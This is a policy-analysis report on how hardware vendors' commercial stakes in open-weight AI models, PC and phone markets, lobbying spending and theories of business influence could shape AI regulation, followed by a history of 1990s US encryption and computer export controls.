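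The lag is shorter when open-weight models of any size are counted. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far too big for a laptop, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Neither estimate covers ordinary phones and laptops, which have much less memory bandwidth than an RTX 5090. Work by Saad-Falcon and colleagues comes closer to covering these devices. They replaced Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from early 2026, with Qwen3.5-9B in two existing assistant programs, and accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points. They then used closed models to analyze the small model's failures, revise its instructions, tools and settings, and sometimes retrain it. Its average score over eight tests rose from 67.4% to 82.3%, close to Claude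 Opus 4.6's 83.5%.

The researchers ran this process separately for each test, so someone who asks an assistant for many different things would probably gain less. The improved model still scored only 47.3% on GAIA, a test of research and multi-step tasks, while Claude scored 62%. Gemma4-E4B, which is closer to what a phone can hold, averaged 63.2% after the same process.

A small model may be enough for a device maker. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that small models can already do most of what people ask of a personal assistant, such as scheduling, writing structured summaries and calling other programs. It concedes that they fall well short in open-ended scientific reasoning, loosely specified programming and tasks that need wide knowledge. Small models are also improving quickly. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that local models' accuracy per watt rose more than fivefold in two years,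 because both the models and the chips improved.

### Whose models run on ordinary devices

Apple announced an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters in 2024 and opened it to app developers the following year. In January 2026, Apple and Google said the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's closed Gemini. Google puts a small version of Gemini, Gemini Nano, on its Pixel phones and on other Android phones, including Samsung's. Microsoft's Phi Silica runs on the NPU in PCs that carry the company's Copilot+ label.

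Because these companies control the operating system, they can install one model and let every app use it, which gives them an advantage when memory is short. An app developer who prefers an open-weight model has to add a separate model file. Three apps that each loaded a 4 GB model would take up 12 GB of a phone's 16 GB of memory.

The weights of these models are on the user's device, but the companies do not offer them for anyone to copy, adapt or run elsewhere. Saad-Falcon and colleagues class Apple's system and Gemini Nano as closed because they run only on the maker's own software and users cannot retrain them. Apple or Google can replace its model through a software update, so a government that objected to the model's behaviour would know which company to contact. A rule on open-weight releases would probably not affect these products.

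Google and Microsoft also publish open-weight models, called Gemma and Phi. They would lose something from strict rules on developers, but each would still have a model to put on phones and PCs.

Chip designers that don't control an operating system need other companies' models more than those that do. Qualcomm, Intel and AMD can sell NPUs to a phone or PC maker that uses Gemini Nano or Phi Silica, but Google or Microsoft then decides what the NPU does. Open-weight models let app developers and device makers decide instead. Lenovo, for example, built its PC assistant AI Now on Meta's Llama.

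Qualcomm still benefits from keeping its software closed, much as Nvidia does with CUDA. Cai and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on the OnePlus 15 and found that Qualcomm's own program processed prompts at 1,464 tokens per second. The open-source program llama.cpp reached 115 tokens per second on the same NPU, mainly because it didn't use the NPU's matrix unit. A developer who wants the chip's full speed therefore has good reason to use Qualcomm's closed code, even though the model is free.

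### Machines that need open weights

Open-weight models matter most to sellers of computers with unusually large memory or fast graphics cards. Ackerman describes a new group of machines designed to run them, including Nvidia's DGX Spark and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo desktops, and RTX Spark laptops that several PC makers build around an Nvidia chip. The best versions have 128 GB of memory, and the laptops cost up to $6,000. Dell, HP and Lenovo sell their own versions of the DGX Spark.

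Graphics cards and Mac Studios have other uses, such as games and video editing, so their makers would still have a market without open weights. The DGX Spark would be much harder to sell. Its buyers include developers who train or test their own models, but most of these developers start from someone else's weights. A closed lab could license its models to run on buyers' own machines, as Google does for customers' data centres, but the leading labs do not offer this to individual buyers.

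The savings depend on how much someone uses AI. Ackerman puts subscriptions to closed models at $20 to $200 per month. At $200, a $6,000 laptop pays for itself in two and a half years, ignoring electricity and the laptop's other uses. At $20, it takes 25 years. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, an average request to Claude Opus 4.6 cost 0.9 cents, so a $999 Mac Mini would have to replace about 111,000 requests to recover its price, or about 100 per day for three years.

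For many buyers, privacy is a stronger reason than cost to run AI on their own machines. UBS analyst David Vogt estimates that businesses buy about 75% of PCs, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026). He expects their demand to hold up fairly well as they consider running sensitive AI work on site.

These machines sell for several thousand dollars each, so they are probably a small part of a market that shipped around 60 million PCs even in a bad quarter. But PC makers have an interest in defending them, because they give customers a reason to buy much more expensive hardware. A rule that stopped new releases of large open-weight models would hurt this business directly. An exemption for models small enough to run on phones and ordinary laptops would protect those products but do much less for a $4,699 workstation. Owners could keep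 the models they already have, but a buyer paying for 128 GB of memory expects better ones to be released.

### Do buyers want AI PCs?

When Microsoft introduced the Copilot+ label in May 2024, it required an NPU of at least 40 TOPS, 16 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage. Microsoft reserved some Windows features, such as Recall, for new hardware with the label. Recall lets users search a record of what has been on their screen. PC makers welcomed the label because it gave people a reason to replace working laptops. The requirement also guaranteed Qualcomm, Intel and AMD a market for larger NPUs, even if buyers never ran a language model on them.

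NPUs spread quickly. Phones had them before PCs, and Apple has put one in every new iPhone model since 2017. In August 2025 the research firm Gartner forecast that AI PCs, meaning PCs with an NPU, would make up 31% of PC shipments that year and 55% in 2026. In 2026 HP's finance chief, Karen Parkhill, said AI PCs were a growing share of the company's shipments.

Such figures don't show that people want the features, because Intel, AMD and Qualcomm now build NPUs into most of their new laptop chips, and someone who needs a new laptop often gets one anyway. Direct evidence of demand is weak. In a 2025 survey by the technology site CNET, 11% of US adults said they upgraded their phones for AI features, down from 18% a year earlier. Kevin Terwilliger, Dell's head of product, told the magazine *PC Gamer* in January 2026 that AI was not why consumers were buying PCs, and that it probably confused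 them.

Businesses may value local AI more, and the software has improved since those remarks. Ackerman says agent programs such as OpenClaw and Hermes, which let a model take actions on the computer, have made local models practical. These programs are most useful on expensive machines, because agents read and write far more tokens than a chat does. The typical Copilot+ laptop, with 16 GB of memory, has gained less from them.

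### The memory shortage

In 2026 the same AI boom that gave PC makers something new to advertise also took much of their memory. The research firms broadly agree about the third quarter:

| Research firm | Change from a year earlier | PCs shipped |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | −20.1% | 62.7 million |
| Counterpoint | −21% | – |
| Gartner | −22.4% | 55.4 million |

The figures come from IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026), Kang's *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026* (2026) and Kobie's *Gartner: PC shipments collapse by nearly a quarter* (2026). The totals differ because each firm defines a PC differently. According to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite*, the three largest makers, Lenovo, HP and Dell, together shipped 11.6 million fewer PCs than a year earlier. That was nearly three quarters of the total fall.

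Part of the drop was due to timing. IDC says makers and shops had stocked up in the first half of 2026 to get ahead of price rises, so they ordered less in the third quarter. Shipments in late 2025 were also unusually high because Microsoft was ending support for Windows 10 and many companies were replacing old machines.

Memory costs explain much of the rest. Gartner told Kobie that the cost of DRAM, the main memory in PCs and phones, rose fivefold in the year to the second quarter, and that PC makers passed this on to customers. Estimates of AI's share of memory depend on what they count. Kobie cites one report that AI will use a fifth of DRAM capacity in 2026. IDC says supply agreements and AI orders already account for about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

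PC makers protected their revenue by putting scarce memory into more expensive machines. Revenue in HP's PC division rose 18% in the second quarter while its unit sales fell 16%, TechSpot reports, so it took in about 40% more per unit. Revenue rose 20% in Dell's PC division and nearly 30% in Lenovo's PC and device business. In July, Bonk (2026) had noted the same pattern across the industry in *PC shipments just fell for the first time in two years*.

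Makers' revenue can rise without their earning an extra margin on AI. Suppose a $1,000 laptop contains $50 of memory. If the cost of the memory rises fivefold and the maker passes on the extra $200, the laptop's price rises by 20%, the same increase IDC forecasts for the average PC price in 2026. The maker earns no more per laptop. AI PCs also tend to have newer processors and more memory, so buyers would pay more for them even if the NPU did nothing. These sales figures therefore can't show how much of the price is a premium for AI.

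All three companies also reported those results before the third-quarter slump. Higher prices can offset a 16% fall in units, but larger falls are harder to offset. Kang expects a 27% decline in the fourth quarter. IDC forecasts that PC shipments will drop another 11.2% in 2027 and that the memory shortage will last until late 2028 (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*). It expects only a slight recovery in 2028 (TechSpot, 2026, *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005*).

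Phone makers face similar losses. Android Authority reports that IDC expects average smartphone prices to rise by about 29% in 2026 and shipments to fall by about 14%. IDC also expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Cheap phones have the least memory and are the least able to run a language model, so the share of phones that can run one will rise as cheap phones disappear, even if people don't buy more of the capable ones.

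The memory shortage makes on-device AI both more attractive to PC makers and harder to deliver. They need to justify higher prices, and the ability to run private AI without a subscription is one of the few new things they can offer. But useful local models need more memory, the part that has become so expensive. A maker with a fixed supply of memory could build one 128 GB workstation or eight 16 GB laptops. The workstation makes sense only if it earns more than the eight laptops, which requires buyers who really want to run large models.

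In 2026, memory costs affect every PC and phone, while only a minority of buyers choose a machine for the open-weight models it can run. Makers of ordinary devices therefore probably care more about getting memory than about rules on open weights. Restricting open weights would do little to free up memory, since developers of closed models also need it for their data centres. Companies that also sell workstations, graphics cards or servers have the most reason to resist such rules.

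### What each company has at stake

The last column of this table is a judgement of how much of each company's business would suffer if new open-weight models stopped appearing. It leaves out the cost of a compulsory control built into every device, which would affect Apple and HP even though they depend on open weights less than AMD does.

| Company | Its own small model for devices | Products that benefit from open weights | Effect of the memory shortage | Stake in open weights |
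|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | Macs with large memory | Higher costs for every device | Small |
| Microsoft | Phi Silica | Cloud hosting of open models | Fewer new Windows PCs | Medium, mostly as a cloud company, and offset by its share in OpenAI |
| Qualcomm | None in wide use | Phone and PC chips, for makers and developers who want a choice of models | Fewer phones and PCs to put chips in | Medium |
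| Intel | None in wide use | PC processors and Arc Pro graphics cards | Fewer PCs to put chips in | Medium |
| AMD | None in wide use | Ryzen AI Max and Halo machines, Radeon cards, data-centre chips | Fewer PC chips sold, but strong data-centre demand | Large |
| Samsung | Yes, and it also uses Gemini Nano | Memory chips, more than phones | Costlier phones, but higher income from memory | Small for phones, medium for memory |
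| Dell | None in wide use | AI workstations and servers | Fewer PCs at higher prices, but strong server demand | Large |
| HP | None in wide use | AI workstations | Fewer PCs at higher prices, with no server business to make up for it | Medium |
| Lenovo | Has used Llama for its PC assistant | AI workstations, servers and its assistant | Fewer PCs and phones at higher prices, but it also sells servers | Medium to large |

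## How does a commercial interest become a limit on what governments can pass?

Nvidia, AMD and Dell would lose business if new open-weight models stopped appearing. Economists and political scientists have described several ways a company can weaken or prevent a law that threatens its business. Lobbying is the most visible. Others depend on what officials fear or don't know, and can work even when the company does nothing.

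### Small groups with large stakes

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often organize more easily than large ones. People who stand to gain from a law will benefit whether or not they helped pass it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. One person's effort also makes almost no difference in a large group, whereas a single member of a small group may gain enough from the law to justify doing all the work.

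Suppose a safety rule would be worth $10 to each of 100 million households and would cost one chip designer $500 million. The public would gain $1 billion, twice what the company would lose. But a household that spent a day campaigning could gain only $10, and it would get the $10 anyway if others campaigned successfully. The chip designer would expect to break even if it spent $5 million, about what Nvidia spent on federal lobbying in 2025, and made the rule just one percentage point less likely to pass.

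Vendors can also free-ride on each other. HP gains if Nvidia persuades Congress not to regulate open-weight models, whether or not HP helps. Olson expected the members of a group with the most at stake to contribute the most. If he is right, Nvidia will do most of the lobbying, and PC makers will do little more than sign letters.

George Stigler, another economist, argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors, and that politicians supply it in return for votes and money. Part of his evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

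Stigler's argument fits closed AI labs at least as well as hardware vendors. A costly licensing rule could protect a rich lab from competition by developers who give their models away. Nvidia sells chips to both, so it would gain less from such a rule.

### Who pays and who gains

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The examples in this table apply his categories to AI.

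| Wilson's category | Who gains | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client politics | A few | Many | A subsidy for companies that build servers for open models |
| Entrepreneurial politics | Many | A few | A compulsory safety control that chip designers must develop and pay for |
| Interest-group politics | A few | A few others | A ban on Chinese open-weight models, which would help some American developers and hurt companies that host the Chinese models |
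| Majoritarian politics | Many | Many | Tax-funded safety testing of new models |

In entrepreneurial politics, a law would hurt an organized group and help people who are not organized. Wilson thought such laws usually need a campaigner who can get the public's attention, often after a scandal or disaster. In the classic case, Ralph Nader's attacks on General Motors helped persuade Congress to pass a federal car safety law in 1966, although carmakers had long resisted one.

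The category can change if every PC maker has to add the same control and can raise its prices to pay for it, because buyers then bear much of the cost and the makers have less reason to fight the requirement.

### Investment and share prices

Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business would have political power even without lobbyists. In a market economy, companies decide where to invest and how many people to employ, and voters blame the government when jobs disappear. Officials therefore avoid policies they expect to discourage investment, and may drop an idea before any company has heard of it.

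Nvidia is now large enough for its commercial interests to matter to governments. *Jensen Huang*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, reports that Nvidia and TSMC have pledged to invest $500 billion over four years to build AI servers in the United States. Some legislators also have their own money at stake. Nvidia is one of the most popular stocks in Congress, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site.

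However, Nvidia's share price fell after DeepSeek released an open-weight model, so concern for the price doesn't always favour open weights. An official who wanted to protect it would have a clear reason to oppose export controls but a weaker one to defend open models.

Lindblom's argument also depends on whether a company could plausibly invest less. Nvidia would be unlikely to stop selling chips to American data centres because Congress required developers to test their models. And his theory is hard to test, because there is little evidence of bills that legislators were afraid to write.

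### Quiet issues and technical knowledge

Business influence also varies with salience, meaning how much attention an issue gets from voters and the press. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated corporate takeovers, using newspaper coverage to measure salience. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when few voters cared. Politicians deferred to their expertise, and governments often left the details to committees where business was well represented. Managers had much less success on executive pay, which angered voters.

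AI in general now draws public and political attention. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to it, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Roughly 80% of Americans support rules for AI safety and data security even if these slow development, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. But a voter who worries about jobs or data centres may have no opinion on whether a law should exempt open-weight models below a certain size, so vendors could get the exemption they want even if they lose the argument over whether to regulate AI.

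Officials often need vendors' help with the details of a rule. Before requiring a control in every AI chip, a government would have to know how much the control would cost and how easily users could disable it. The chip's designer knows most about both, and would also have to build the control. According to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators in December 2026 that a senior Commerce Department official had asked him to help work out the terms for selling advanced chips to Chinese companies.

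In "Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than change legislators' minds. They provide research, drafting and political advice so that these allies can get more done. A vendor with a few allies in Congress could therefore have considerable influence without converting any opponents.

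Experience in government makes lobbyists more effective. Four of the five people Nvidia listed as its lobbyists in early 2026 had worked in Congress or for federal agencies. One of them had lobbied for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade group, a year earlier.

Research on AI policy points to similar methods. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research and nine control of information. The interviews show what the experts worried about but not how often the methods worked, and the study covered the AI industry in general rather than hardware vendors.

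Officials can also get technical advice from universities or a vendor's competitors. Vendors have the most power over a rule when they all give the same advice and nobody outside the industry can check it.

### What happened on 98 issues

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) tested whether money decides policy by checking whether the side with more of it usually won, using a random sample of 98 issues on which organizations were lobbying the US federal government. Random selection mattered because researchers who study only famous fights may pick ones in which business did unusually well or badly.

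The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional staff between 1999 and 2002 and studied 20,000 lobbying reports, according to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine. They grouped all the companies, campaigners and officials who wanted the same result on an issue into a "side". Baumgartner (2008) reported 214 sides in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, a university lecture. The researchers followed each issue for four years and compared the sides' resources with the outcomes.

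About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, according to the publisher's summary on Chicago Reference. One reason is that many sides included both rich and poor groups, and wealthy groups often opposed one another. Existing policy was also hard to change. Policymakers have limited attention, and defenders of existing policy do well by arguing that the results of a change are uncertain, according to a review from the Cato Institute.

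Wealth may still affect policy in ways these findings don't capture. Existing policy reflects earlier victories, as Baumgartner pointed out in the lecture, so a powerful group may only want to keep what it has. The sample also leaves out proposals that nobody lobbied on, where Lindblom would expect business to have the most power.

"Testing Theories of American Politics" (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) is less reassuring. It compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and major interest groups, and found that affluent citizens and business groups had substantial influence while average citizens had almost no independent influence. The Sunlight Foundation's "How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox" (2014) argues that the two studies can both be right, because a few leading groups may often get their way even though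 the total spending on opposing sides cancels out. Nvidia may now be one of those groups, but it was a much smaller company when the researchers collected their data.

The difficulty of changing existing policy matters especially for open-weight models. The United States had no general law against releasing them when the debate began, so vendors who oppose such a law only have to keep things as they are. Suppose a proposed restriction has a 60% chance of failing without vendor influence and an 80% chance with it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that vendors had influence should raise that only to 57% after seeing the proposal fail.

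The same problem affects lobbyists' own claims of success. According to the Revolving Door Project, TechNet, a trade association whose members include Nvidia, says it took part in debates on 808 state and territorial bills in 2025 and that its position prevailed 87% of the time. Most state bills fail anyway, so an association can achieve a high success rate by opposing many of them.

### What the companies spend

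Nvidia spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and nearly eight times as much in 2025. The table combines Issue One's figures for companies with the Revolving Door Project's figures for three trade associations that Nvidia belongs to.

| Organization | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | about +8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | nearly +12% |
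| Microsoft | $10.1 million | −2% |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | +673% |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | about +70% |
| Information Technology Industry Council | $2.88 million | – |
| TechNet | $1.97 million | – |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | $1.82 million | – |

Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) reports that the technology industry spent $109 million on lobbying in 2025. That total covers software and internet companies as well as chip designers, and Nvidia's share was less than 5%.

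Nvidia had a strong financial reason to lobby. US export controls had cost it an estimated $50 billion in sales of advanced chips to China, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, about 10,000 times its $4.95 million lobbying budget for the year. At the rate of its October 2026 quarter, Nvidia takes in the equivalent of that budget in less than six minutes. It could afford to spend far more, so the budget is a poor measure of how much it cares about the outcome.

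Nvidia's lobbying costs then levelled off, at $1.29 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.25 million in the second. In the second quarter Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). The leading closed labs can therefore match Nvidia's lobbying budget if they want rules that it opposes. They don't always disagree with Nvidia on open weights, though, since Anthropic also opposes a blanket ban. In August Nvidia also formed a federal political action committee (Lee, 2026, *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying*), which can collect donations from employees and pass them to candidates.

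CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Teter helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to protect technology sales to China. He also helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he was a board member. The association and Nvidia together spent only $6.8 million on lobbying in 2025, so the effort probably lasted more than a year or involved other organizations too.

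### What the records leave out

American companies have to report their federal lobbying every quarter, but the reports are not very precise. ProPublica, a non-profit news organization, explains that lobbyists round the amounts to the nearest $10,000 and don't have to report very small ones. Some organizations wrongly include other costs, such as lobbying state governments.

Lobbying totals also vary with how people add them up. POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Stan's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million. Double counting may explain the gap, because a company's own report should include what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms also report that money.

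The reports don't show how much a company spent on each issue or which side it took. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia named three bills on chip exports and remote access to chips without giving its position on them. It also listed "artificial intelligence" as a subject several times but did not mention open-weight models. Some of the $1.29 million may still have gone towards defending open-weight models. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) reported $500,000 for the first quarter of 2025 across nine areas, including tax, visas, chemicals and export controls.

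A company's list of lobbyists can also omit important people. Sources told CBS News that Teter spoke with government officials several times a day, yet Nvidia did not list him among its five lobbyists in early 2026. The omission does not show that Nvidia broke the law, because an employee generally counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time over three months. As general counsel, Teter still has a formal role in Nvidia's lobbying, because company rules require his approval before anyone lobbies a government on Nvidia's behalf.

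Federal reports also omit most state lobbying and don't show what a company pays its trade associations to lobby. In a resolution published by the investor coalition ICCR (2026), Zevin Asset Management asked Nvidia to disclose both and noted that Intel and Qualcomm already publish their payments to trade associations for lobbying. The federal figures also usually exclude advertising and public letters, so Nvidia's July 2026 letter on open weights may hardly have affected those figures.

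### Testing a claim of influence

Because the spending records reveal so little, a claim that vendors shaped a particular policy needs other evidence. Four questions help to test it:

1. Did vendors want something different from what officials first proposed? If both wanted the same thing, the result can't show who influenced whom. The best evidence is an early draft of the policy and what the vendors said about it at the time.
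2. Did the vendors act? They might have met officials, gone to court, offered an alternative or threatened to withhold a product. If they did nothing, officials may still have feared their reaction, but that claim needs evidence from the officials themselves.
3. Did the policy move their way afterwards? A change that officials had already agreed before the vendors acted doesn't count.
4. Do other causes explain the change as well? Officials may have responded to a court ruling, an election, foreign competition or other companies, or found that the rule could not work.

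Nvidia's campaign against state AI laws shows why the last question matters. Legislators in many states were proposing rules that Nvidia opposed. In early December 2025 Huang urged Congress not to let states regulate AI, the Revolving Door Project reports, and President Trump soon signed an order telling officials to challenge state AI laws. So the answer to each of the first three questions is yes. But OpenAI, Meta and other companies had also asked for limits on state laws. Trump's administration had supported such limits for months, even after the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump would therefore probably have signed the order without Nvidia's campaign.

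## What part did the computer industry play in loosening controls on encryption and computers?

During the 1990s American technology companies fought two sets of federal export controls, one on encryption and one on fast computers. By 2002 the government had lifted most of its limits on encryption and was letting companies sell far more powerful computers to China and Russia without a licence. The companies warned, as many do now about open-weight models, that foreign suppliers would take any business they lost because of American rules.

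### The Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government unlock them. Companies didn't have to use it, but officials hoped to make it the standard by buying a huge number of devices that contained it (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015).

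The method, known as key escrow, had four steps:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. The government kept a copy of that key in two halves, one at the Treasury and the other at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt the conversation.
3. Each chip also sent a small block of data with its serial number and a copy of the temporary key, locked with the permanent one.
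4. Investigators with legal authority could record the call, read the serial number, collect both halves of the permanent key and use it to recover the temporary one.

AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the Clipper chip. In 1992 it had announced a telephone encryption device that gave the government no special access. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each.

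Within weeks, 26 other computer makers, including Apple, Hewlett-Packard and IBM, criticized the plan through their trade association. Two of the 320 public comments NIST received were favourable, and a poll in March 1994 found that 80% of Americans opposed the chip.

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a serious flaw in 1994. A receiving chip checked that the block of data in step 3 was valid before decrypting anything, but a user could pass this check with a block that was useless to investigators. The user could then keep the strong encryption without giving the government access. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic design objective and that its use was voluntary.

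Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's finding the final blow to the Clipper chip, but officials spent several more years promoting versions of key escrow in which private companies would hold the keys.

### Limits on key length

Americans could legally use any encryption within the United States, so the government's main leverage over manufacturers was its control of exports. It classed encryption as a munition and usually refused export licences for products with keys longer than 40 bits.

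Someone without the key can try every possible one, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A computer that could test all the 40-bit keys in an hour would need about seven and a half years to test all the 56-bit keys.

Many companies couldn't afford to make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everybody else, so they sold the weak version everywhere. Export rules therefore limited the encryption that Americans used too. Officials loosened them in stages:

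| Announced | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| Before October 1996 | Keys of up to 40 bits, with exceptions for uses such as banking |
| October 1996 | 56 bits for two years, if the company promised to build products with key recovery |
| September 1998 | 56 bits without that promise, and any length to certain industries |
| September 1999 | Retail products with keys of any length, after one government review, except to seven countries |

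"Key recovery" was the administration's new name for escrow with private key holders. The October 1996 offer split the industry. Apple, IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Digital and Sun were among 11 companies that immediately formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and more than 50 eventually joined. Hardware makers were willing to build in a form of government access in return for larger export markets.

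Some members of the alliance may never have meant to deliver key recovery. Jim Bidzos, head of the encryption company RSA Data Security, joined the alliance and a year later attacked key recovery in the *New York Times*. He later told Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, that some members really wanted to help while others just didn't want to refuse a government proposal.

### Congress and the industry coalition

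In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a study of encryption that Congress had requested. The council recommended that no law should ban any form of encryption within the United States, but it advised the government to relax export controls progressively rather than abolish them. It also found that people could debate the policy sensibly without access to classified information, which weakened officials' claim that critics would agree with them if they saw the classified evidence.

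In the same year, Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have removed most export limits and prohibited compulsory key escrow. The House Judiciary Committee approved a version in May 1997. By September, another committee had replaced the whole text with restrictions on encryption, according to an index of documents kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group. Goodlatte tried again in 1999, and the bill eventually had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House. But overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 if the full House votes, and the bill never became law.

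Companies organized more seriously in March 1998, when nearly 100 businesses, trade associations and non-profit groups launched Americans for Computer Privacy. Its members included Intel, Microsoft, Sun and the National Association of Manufacturers. InternetNews' *Ad Campaign Launched To Fight Encryption Limits* describes the group's television advertisements and its web advertisements, which asked people for their zip code and told them how to contact their representatives in Congress.

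The coalition was trying to raise the salience of a technical issue, which companies seldom do when they expect to win quietly. But by 1998 the FBI and the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications, already supported the restrictions, so the companies had little to lose from public attention.

### The Bernstein case

While companies lobbied, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the US government in 1995. He had written a short encryption program as a student and wanted to publish it, but the government told him he needed an export licence. Putting software on the internet counted as an export because foreigners could download it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) paid for the lawsuit.

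Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. She found the licensing system unconstitutional because it made people get official permission before speaking. President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, and in 1997 Patel ruled against those too. Her decision protected only Bernstein, and the government appealed.

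A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court upheld her ruling in May 1999. The administration announced its change of policy four months later, and after that the court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. Other courts were less sympathetic. In 1996 a judge in Washington dismissed a similar suit by the engineer Phil Karn, who wanted to export a disk of source code that anyone could already legally export in a printed book.

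### The retreat of September 1999

On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length. Officials kept the power to review each product once before export, require reports on where stronger products went, and stop sales to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Most sales of custom products to foreign governments would still need a licence.

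In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), officials explained the change that day. Steinberg named Americans for Computer Privacy and the Computer Systems Policy Project, another industry group, among those the administration had worked with. When a reporter asked whether corporations had pressured the administration, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre answered "No". He said his department had written the first draft because it needed strong encryption for its own networks. He also said he would ask Clinton to veto the SAFE bill, which left out the reviews and reports he wanted.

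Attorney General Janet Reno described the process differently. She said officials had met companies about a year earlier, and the companies had suggested a technical centre to help the police deal with encrypted evidence. The administration now proposed to fund such a centre at the FBI. So the companies had opposed the old policy and also helped to design a replacement that law enforcement could accept. Reno admitted that the change would lead more criminals and terrorists to use encryption.

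Observers at the time weren't sure why the administration had given way. McCullagh (1999), in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, doubted that the SAFE bill fully explained the decision, since senators could block it and Clinton had threatened a veto. He noted that Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president, was in Silicon Valley around the time of the announcement. He also pointed to a clause in the administration's new bill that would let prosecutors use decrypted evidence without revealing how they had decrypted it.

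### Published source code

The new rules took effect in January 2000 and were looser for published source code than for commercial products. Anyone could post encryption source code on the internet without a government review if they charged no fee or royalty for products made with it. They only had to send the government the web address or a copy of the code by the time they published it. They could not knowingly send the code to the seven countries, but posting it where anyone could download it didn't count as doing so.

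The Federal Register (2000) says officials made this change partly to take account of open-source software development. In 2011 the Commerce Department went further and removed some publicly available encryption programs from its export rules, even in ready-to-run form, which people can't easily read.

### How much was due to the companies?

Jarvis and Martin asked 55 people who had been involved in key escrow for interviews about why the government gave it up. About a dozen agreed, including former officials from the White House, the NSA and the Commerce Department. The majority thought the companies had mattered most. Bruce McConnell, who helped run the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor".

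The interviews took place more than 20 years after the events, and people who had managed a failed policy may prefer some explanations to others. They mainly cover the end of key escrow, which Jarvis and Martin place in late 1997, although companies had to submit key-recovery plans until September 1998, according to the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998). They cover the export decision of 1999 in less detail. Still, the interviews and the documents from the time help to separate the companies' influence from other causes.

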